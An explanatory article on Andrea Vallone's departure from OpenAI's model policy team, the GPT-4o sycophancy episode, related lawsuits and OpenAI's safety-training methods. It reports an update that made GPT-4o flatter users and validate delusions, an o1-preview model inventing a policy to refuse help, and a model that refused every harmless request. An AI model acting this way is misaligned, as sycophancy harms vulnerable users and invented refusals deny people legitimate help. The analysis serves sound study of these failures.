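# Andrea Vallone's 2025 departure from OpenAI's model policy team

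## Vallone's job at OpenAI and the controversy over distressed ChatGPT users

Andrea Vallone built and led model policy, the OpenAI safety research team that decided how ChatGPT should respond to risky requests and, in 2025, to users in mental distress. In November 2025, WIRED reported that Vallone would leave at the end of the year. In January 2026, Vallone joined the alignment team at Anthropic, a rival company that makes Claude.

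The timing of Vallone's departure drew attention. For most of 2025, OpenAI had faced accusations, first in the press and then in court, that ChatGPT had fed some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. Vallone ran the company's research on how the chatbot should respond to such users.

### From platform policy to model policy

Vallone's background is in platform policy. The Org, a third-party directory of company staff, lists Vallone as a former product policy manager for "integrity" at Facebook, with a focus on health and climate content, algorithmic transparency and recommendations. It also lists several earlier roles at the public relations firm Edelman. The directory's job titles may be inexact.

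Vallone worked at OpenAI for three years, according to Field (2026) in The Verge article *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, and so must have joined around when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Vallone built the model policy team, worked on how to deploy GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), and helped develop training methods such as rule-based rewards. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* gives the same outline. In a LinkedIn post that Field quotes, Vallone described spending the last year of the job researching what a model should do when a user relies on it too heavily or shows early signs of a mental health problem, which the post called "a question with almost no established precedents."

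"Policy" in the team's name refers to rules for how models should handle requests, not to lobbying. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which Vallone co-authored, distinguishes a content policy, which classifies the requests that count as unsafe, from a behavior policy, which sets how the model should handle each class. A model might refuse one kind of request and comply fully with a harmless request that resembles it. The model policy team wrote rules of this kind and helped train models to follow them.

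Joanne Jang led a separate group called model behavior. Roughly, model policy worked on what ChatGPT's answers should contain when the stakes were high, while model behavior worked on its tone in all conversations. Their work overlapped. WIRED described model behavior as another group concerned with distressed users, and a chatbot that agrees too readily is more than a problem of tone when the user is delusional. In August 2025, before Vallone's exit became public, OpenAI folded the model behavior team into its larger post-training group, and Jang left the role to start a new team.

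Developers teach a model rules and tone during post-training. A model trained only on raw text can continue a passage, but it has no settled manner towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. One such signal comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. OpenAI combines several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, user approval and adherence to its Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave). The weight given to each signal matters because a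 model can get a higher total score by pleasing people if approval counts for enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and, more seriously, was by OpenAI's own account "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April staff had noticed a problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began moving users back to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable".

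In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes reward agreement, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, so it is uncertain exactly how much the thumbs data contributed.

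Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests. People also seemed to like it in a small A/B test, in which some users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance did not yet inform release decisions. Managers relied on the favorable test results and released the model. A week later the company called that decision "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavioral faults as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It also conceded that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said it would become a larger part of its safety work.

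OpenAI named no individuals, and its account does not show whether Vallone or the model policy team supported or opposed the decision to launch. It does show that in the spring of 2025 the company was funding research in the field Vallone led but releasing models without using it.

People took chatbot sycophancy more seriously as reports of real harm accumulated. A New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The brief describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval single-mindedly, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers. By that definition, the April update was an extreme case of a general weakness in training on approval, which withdrawing one version could not fix.

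### Two complaints in one month

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then the company claimed more than 700 million weekly users, and a vocal number of them found the new model cold. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* says they "revolted". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT caused his death and that it discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

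After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations, but it denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Its lawyers argued in November 2025 that Raine had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two positions conflict less on the facts than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still do damage elsewhere in the same conversation, so a court would have to weigh the whole exchange.

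On 16 September, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on harm from AI chatbots, at which Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified. His testimony did not establish causation, since no opposing lawyer tested it, but it turned a dispute between the family and OpenAI into a national political issue. On the same day, Altman announced stricter treatment of teenage users.

### The lawsuits of November 2025 and their status

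On 6 November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the seven suits, in which the parents of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

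OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. This work, which the company cited as part of its public defence, was Vallone's research area.

In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. They cite a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, agreement that mirrors the user's feelings, and round-the-clock availability that can crowd out other people. Most of these features plainly exist, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove that OpenAI chose them to create dependence or that they caused the injuries.

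The order of 3 February 2026 brought together twelve cases, including Raine and the seven from November. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy decided only that one court should manage the cases jointly, and made no finding on whether any allegation is true. He paused the cases until a trial judge took over. By early August, that trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

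By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest, also covered in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, months after Vallone left OpenAI. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy. If he is right, the safeguards of late 2025 did not prevent such conversations.

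Much now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even without proof that it was careless. OpenAI argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from those rules. The families respond that the choices that shaped how the chatbot talks to users are design defects like any other. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. That precedent favors OpenAI, though presumably few of those cases involved software that converses. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

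In April 2026, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. He held that the state proceedings would not resolve every claim in the case. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed their own suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI deceptively advertised safety it did not deliver, especially to parents. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency. These cases may be harder for OpenAI to narrow, because a state that sues over misleading claims does not first have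 to win the argument about products and services.

### Warmth, engagement and the team's problem

In November 2025, a day before the news of Vallone's departure, The New York Times published a long investigation of OpenAI's conduct. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found nearly 50 cases of people who went through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. This count does not show how common such crises are or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

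The inside account is stronger evidence because it partly matches what OpenAI had already admitted. According to Gizmodo's summary, the model behavior team had opened a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy before a release, and the company went ahead because of its performance metrics. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI gave much the same account of the April update but was softer on one point. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while acknowledging that staff had discussed the risk for some time. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger left in the spring of 2024, so the remark applies much more to the general danger of training chatbots to keep people coming back than to any decision made in 2025.

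OpenAI responded by hiring a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025 and speeding up its work on tests for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been running for years. Experts told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

A team like model policy has a difficult task because the same chatbot qualities can help one user and harm another. People enjoy using a warm, agreeable chatbot that remembers what they tell it, and they return to it. But for someone who is isolated or losing touch with reality, that warmth can deepen the attachment and that agreement can confirm a delusion. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits do not distinguish users who are harmed from users who are helped, since a dependent user may well appear very satisfied. A rule that tells the model to disagree, or to direct the user to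 friends or a doctor, will probably lower both measures. Making the chatbot cold is also risky, because a distressed person who feels rebuffed may stop confiding in anyone or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reportedly told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Around the same time Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions and restore more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o.

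## How written safety rules were turned into model behavior

Vallone co-authored three OpenAI papers on methods for making a chatbot follow written safety rules. OpenAI developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4, used deliberative alignment on its o-series reasoning models, such as o1, and developed safe-completions for GPT-5.

The three papers have ten, fifteen and seven authors, and only Vallone, Alec Helyar and Alex Beutel worked on all of them. None of the papers separates Vallone's contribution from the rest. The 2024 results are out of date because OpenAI has long since replaced the models involved, but the methods still show how much a model's behavior depends on whoever writes its policies.

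### Rule-based rewards

The older way to teach a model safety rules is to explain the rules to people and have them rate the model's replies. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* gives an example of how this goes wrong. When annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm, some favored replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A model trained on those rankings learns the same preference. To remove it, the company has to relabel the data or collect new data, and repeat this whenever someone notices another gap in the instructions.

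In the team's own experiment, its first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings came with an example of a bad refusal, so the model never learned that refusing could be a mistake. The safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's data.

Rule-based rewards replace most of the human ratings with a checklist. The team started from a content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It also had a behavior policy with three types of response: compliance, a flat refusal and a "soft refusal", a sympathetic reply that declines the dangerous part. In the self-harm area, the model should comply with a request for a summary of suicide statistics or a story in which a character dies by suicide, but give a soft refusal if users say they want to hurt themselves or ask how.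 The team broke the response types down into 21 propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about a single reply.

Suppose a user writes that they cannot go on and asks for a way to end their life. The content policy classes this as a request for self-harm instructions, and the behavior policy calls for a soft refusal. A good reply must acknowledge the user's emotional state, gently encourage them to seek help and mention professional help. It must not judge or insult the user or describe suicide methods. The checklist also marks a reply down for claiming human feelings, prescribing solutions or listing specific resources, and this last rule solves the hotline problem.

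A second language model, the grader, reads the conversation and the reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of answering yes is a number between 0 and 1, written φ. Each φ gets a weight w, and the weighted sum goes on top of the ordinary reward:

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only to predict what people find helpful. To set the weights, the team had a model write four replies of known quality to each prompt, including an ideal one and some deliberately flawed ones. The team then fitted the weights by penalising any pair in which the better reply did not score at least one point higher. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about twenty weights for each response type.

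In a made-up example, the ordinary reward model gives 3 points to a reply that lists methods, because it answers the question, and 2 points to a sympathetic reply that declines. If the rules subtract 4 from the first score and add 2 to the second, the totals are −1 and 4, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the sympathetic reply.

The paper includes replies from three models to a request of this kind. The model trained only to be helpful gave a US hotline number. The model trained on human safety ratings was sympathetic but did not suggest professional help. The model trained with rule-based rewards acknowledged the user's feelings, pointed to mental health professionals and declined the request. The team labelled this last reply "ideal", which it was by the rules used to train the model. The experiment did not address the clinical question of whether it was the best thing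 to say to a suicidal person.

The method needed little human labor. Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and training used about 6,700 safety-related prompts. Members of the team then judged replies without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies with no unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
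| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only when both are high. It also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. That is reasonable for a question about stealing a base in baseball, which the model trained on human ratings needlessly refused to answer. It is much less reasonable for questions about suicide, where one dangerous reply can matter more than any number of needless refusals. Someone who weighted the errors that way might well prefer the model trained on human ratings, which gave no unsafe replies.

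The score of 97.1 does not cover self-harm requests, which call for a soft refusal. The human evaluation contained 283 prompts that called for compliance, 70 that called for a flat refusal, and none that called for a soft one. In separate automated tests, the style of soft refusals was poor at the default settings, which included about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as harmless ones in training. The style improved when the team made the two numbers roughly equal.

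The paper assumes that the "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on both policies and treats their design, which was the model policy team's work, as "out of scope". Rule-based rewards made the team's documents easier to revise, though they did not show whether a revised policy was any good. After a policy change, engineers could rewrite a few propositions and refit the weights instead of retraining annotators.

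### Deliberative alignment

With rule-based rewards, the policy determines the scores, but the model in training never reads it. It has to work out the rules from thousands of rewarded and unrewarded replies. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and fourteen co-authors, describes the procedure:

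1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts along with the policy for that kind of request. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies (its "chain of thought") and then answers.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
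4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers.

The method works because the third step removes the rules from what the model sees but keeps the reasoning that refers to them. The model has to learn the rules to reproduce that reasoning, and no human has to write example answers. Later, when a user sends a risky request, the model can recall the relevant rule and reason about it before replying.

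The first results appeared in OpenAI's o1 system card (2024), which compared o1 with GPT-4o. On a difficult set of requests for forbidden content, the share of safe replies rose from 71% with GPT-4o to 92% with o1. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the score against the most effective tenth of attacks rose from 0.22 to 0.72. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless requests, so it did not improve by refusing more. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in far more than its safety training, so these gains can't be attributed to deliberative alignment alone.

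On the self-harm part of OpenAI's standard test, GPT-4o already gave safe replies 98% of the time and o1 reached 100%, which left almost no room for improvement. The breakdown of the harder test has no self-harm category. Yet GPT-4o is the main model at issue in the 2025 lawsuits. The standard test checked whether a reply contained content that OpenAI's policy forbids, such as instructions. A reply can pass and still flatter a delusion or encourage a lonely user to keep chatting, which is much closer to what the plaintiffs complain of.

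Training a model to reason about policy also produced a new kind of mistake. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check about 100,000 replies from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for deception. In 91 cases, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, it refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it had reasoned that this would be cheating. Such mistakes are rare, and this one did little harm, but an invented rule against discussing grief would be worse.

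The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*, which is that the method helps only if the written rules are right and the model agrees with their purpose. Mowshowitz praises it as a way to stop a model from making mistakes within a fixed set of rules, and compares it to telling a person to slow down and consult the manual. Mowshowitz worries mainly about much more capable systems that might follow the letter of the rules while pursuing other goals. The concern about bad rules applies to ordinary chatbots too, because a model that reasons carefully from a bad rule will apply it more consistently.

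Later research on open models suggests that models may not fully absorb safety rules. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to teach smaller ones to reason about safety. The smaller models learned the reasoning but still gave some unsafe replies, which internally resembled the output of the original model, before this training. For many prompts that drew an unsafe reply, more than half of eight further attempts were safe. When the researchers generated eight replies and chose the one least like the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but performance on mathematics and general knowledge dropped somewhat. OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning rather than a stronger teacher's, so these figures may not apply to them. The results still suggest that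 one correct refusal is weak evidence that a model has absorbed a rule.

Another 2026 paper, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, describes training a model on a different kind of policy text that combines short, simple safety codes with illustrative cases. In one published example, a small model trained this way reasoned correctly to a refusal without ever having the detailed rules. If this result holds more widely, good examples could replace parts of the long specifications that policy writers now produce.

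### Safe-completions

Both earlier methods relied heavily on refusal, so the model's response depended on the user's apparent intent. If two people ask for the same information, one in neutral technical language and one in a way that sounds threatening, a model trained to refuse bad intent may answer the first fully and refuse the second. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) instead judged whether the model's reply was safe. Under their approach, the model should help as much as it can without producing unsafe content.

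The method builds on deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, two reward models each score the reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

Helpfulness can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it supports the user's well-being and underlying goals in some other way. The numbers below are invented, for a user who asks for something dangerous:

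| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a safe, useful alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. When rewards are added, as in rule-based rewards, a very helpful unsafe reply can still score highest unless the penalty is large enough. A bare refusal also scores poorly under multiplication, so training favors replies that include something useful. The formula is less strict in the middle of the scale. A reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 earns 0.72, more than the safe alternative in the table, even though it departs slightly from the policy. The results therefore depend heavily on how harshly the safety model scores borderline cases.

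The change also meant rewriting the content policy. Under OpenAI's old rules on illicit behavior, the model was supposed to refuse anything that looked like a request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new rules base the decision on whether the reply would meaningfully help a wrongdoer. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model can now give a general overview of well-known methods, but no practical guidance. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

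Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two otherwise matched models, one trained with refusals and one with safe-completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but these differ in many other respects, so the matched pair is the cleaner test. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with the rest tied.

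Helpfulness improved the most, while safety was about the same or slightly better. Automated grading of a larger set of prompts produced similar results, except for a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

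Other researchers have since tried to get similar behavior without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it generates text, pushing it first to refuse and then gradually towards an explanation and a safe alternative. On two small open models, this made replies to harmful requests more constructive and largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

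### Applying the methods to distressed users

OpenAI's safe-completions tests did not cover mental health. The main set of about 9,000 prompts, drawn from production traffic, dealt with illicit behavior, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and human reviewers saw only the prompts about illicit behavior. In principle, the method suits users in distress well, because "indirect helpfulness" explicitly includes the user's well-being. But the safety score can only penalise what a policy defines as a violation. A user might believe that strangers are sending them coded messages and want the chatbot to agree. If no policy treats agreement as unsafe, the safety score s is 1 and the reward r equals the helpfulness score h. A reply that affirms the delusion then gets a high reward if the helpfulness model scores agreement highly.

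Something like this gap appeared in GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the earlier GPT-5, which already had safe-completion training, scored only 27% on difficult mental health conversations. The score was measured against taxonomies that OpenAI used to improve the model's successor.

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. According to Futurism, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, and GPT-4o refused. The two models differ in many ways and the campaigners decided what counted as harmful, so this was not a controlled test of safe-completions. Still,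 one would fear this result from a method that rewards a model for finding something helpful to say.

The suicide note is also a case where the policy may be more at fault than the training. The example policy in the rule-based rewards paper required the model to comply with fictional requests about self-harm. A novelist might have good reason to request such a note, but a suicidal teenager could use the same words. A model that follows the policy perfectly will write the note for both, unless the policy requires it to look for signs of risk elsewhere in the conversation.

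That is harder than it sounds because all three methods reward individual replies. The grader may see the earlier conversation, but none of the 21 propositions covers a pattern across many replies, such as hours of agreement or a user who has stopped mentioning friends. Each reply could pass even if the conversation as a whole harmed the user, which is a serious limitation for the users Vallone's team worried about most.

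There is also disagreement about whether detailed rules are the right tool for emotional conversations. Anthropic trains its models on a long document about values and judgment, which *Claude's Constitution* describes as directly shaping Claude's behavior. The Decoder reported that Anthropic now reserves rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions. One of Anthropic's examples of a rule that can backfire is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Rule-based rewards required almost exactly that in soft refusals. The requirement seems sensible for someone who has just asked about suicide methods, but a grieving user who already sees a therapist may feel brushed off by the same advice. A written policy can make an exception for that user if its writers think of the case in advance. A model that relies on judgment might handle the case without an exception, but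 its developers would find it harder to check in advance what it will do.

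## What OpenAI's October 2025 report on distressed users measured

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and reports how much better a new version of GPT-5 responded to them. WIRED reported that model policy led this work, which makes the report the best public evidence of what Vallone's team did that year. The report lists only OpenAI as its author.

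The report concerns an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI released on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day as the report, contains more detailed test scores.

### How OpenAI defined a bad response

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff define the problem by mapping the kinds of possible harm, and begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and user research. They check their definitions and policies with outside experts. Then they try to reduce the risk through post-training and product changes, and measure again to see whether that worked.

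OpenAI used taxonomies both to train the model and to score it. Each taxonomy describes the features of a kind of sensitive conversation and gives examples of desired and undesired responses.

The report covers three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI began its new mental health taxonomy with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It believed its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Eating disorders were not among the three areas, although campaigners had included them in their tests of GPT-5 that month. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

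More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, while others analysed or rated models' responses or gave general advice. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had reported that just over 90 physicians had helped with the company's mental health research.

In one published example, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's response acknowledges the user's fear but states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It then offers a breathing and grounding exercise and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor. Under this taxonomy, agreeing with the delusion is undesired, so training can penalise it.

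Another example, which OpenAI chose to illustrate good behavior, shows how hard such responses are to write well. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to human relationships rather than replace them. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected that the question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. (The column's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

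### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overstate the total.

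These are counts of people whose messages contain warning signs, not of people ChatGPT harmed. Nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and any service with 800 million users will have many who are distressed. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use it, or follow them over time.

Some clinicians thought OpenAI was understating the danger. In the New York Times investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, they pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population and might be vulnerable to constant validation. That estimate is compatible with the 0.07%, which covers only people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week.

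A further difficulty is that even a very good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's own estimate of 0.01% of messages. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages:

- 100 messages show real signs, and the detector catches 99 of them.
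- 999,900 messages do not, and the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.
- The detector flags about 1,099 messages in total, of which 99, or 9%, are real cases.

Simply counting the flags would give eleven times the true number of cases. If the false-alarm rate then rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the count would nearly double even if the users hadn't changed. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, for instance by having people check a sample. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't check the correction.

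Rarity also makes human review difficult. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

The estimates are now more than a year old. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, and by September the company counted more than a billion. At the 2025 rates, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other groups. Those rates may no longer hold, since both the users and the models have changed. OpenAI's updates in February and May 2026 gave no new prevalence estimates.

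### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI compared the October model with earlier ones in three ways. It classed any response that did not fully comply with the taxonomy as "undesired", so the term covers minor lapses as well as dangerous replies.

| Area | Production traffic: fewer undesired responses than the August GPT-5 | Automated tests: compliance of the August and October GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
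|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

All three measures improved in every area. But they used different conversations, judges and baselines, so their average would not correspond to any real comparison.

The units differ too. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. Measured the same way, failures in the automated tests fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm and by 94% for emotional reliance. Responses about suicide and self-harm therefore improved least in the automated tests and most in the clinicians' ratings.

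The production estimate is the closest to what users experienced, but it is also the hardest to verify because OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare and therefore hard to detect reliably. For suicide and self-harm, the company attributes the 65% drop to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the figure does not measure the effect of training alone.

The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and another language model graded the replies. According to the OpenAI addendum, the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This favors the newer model, which would probably fail in somewhat different places and so score higher on its predecessor's failures even if it were no better overall. Scores rose less on two older self-harm tests in the addendum, from 87% to 93% when users expressed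 intent and from 80.5% to 89% when they asked for instructions.

Clinicians rated 677, 630 and 507 responses in the three areas. They compared the October model with GPT-4o rather than with the August GPT-5, which may explain part of the gap between their ratings and the other figures. If the August model was in some respects worse than GPT-4o, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test suggested, some of the October improvement only reversed that decline. OpenAI also published these results as relative reductions, without the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 in 100 to about 6.

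OpenAI also reported a result for long conversations, where it had already admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult examples in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The result does not show how well the models resist a delusion that builds up over several hours.

### How strong the evidence is

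OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, trained the model on them and then graded it against them. As with rule-based rewards, a high score shows that the model learned the rules but doesn't show whether they are right. The clinicians are a partial check because they have their own professional standards. However, they worked with the company, and some of their group had written the ideal responses.

Two clinicians judging whether a response was desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance. If two people each approved 80% of responses at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. OpenAI did not publish a figure corrected for chance. When experts differ this much, a model can score 97% only against a taxonomy in which many of the disputed cases have already been settled, so the score should not be read as near-perfect care. Someone has to settle those cases before a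 model can learn anything consistent, and at OpenAI this was largely Vallone's field.

None of the three measures is a health outcome, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. OpenAI did not report whether users slept better, contacted a doctor or were less likely to hurt themselves. A fully compliant response may not help, since the user can ignore it, and a clumsy one might still persuade someone to call a friend.

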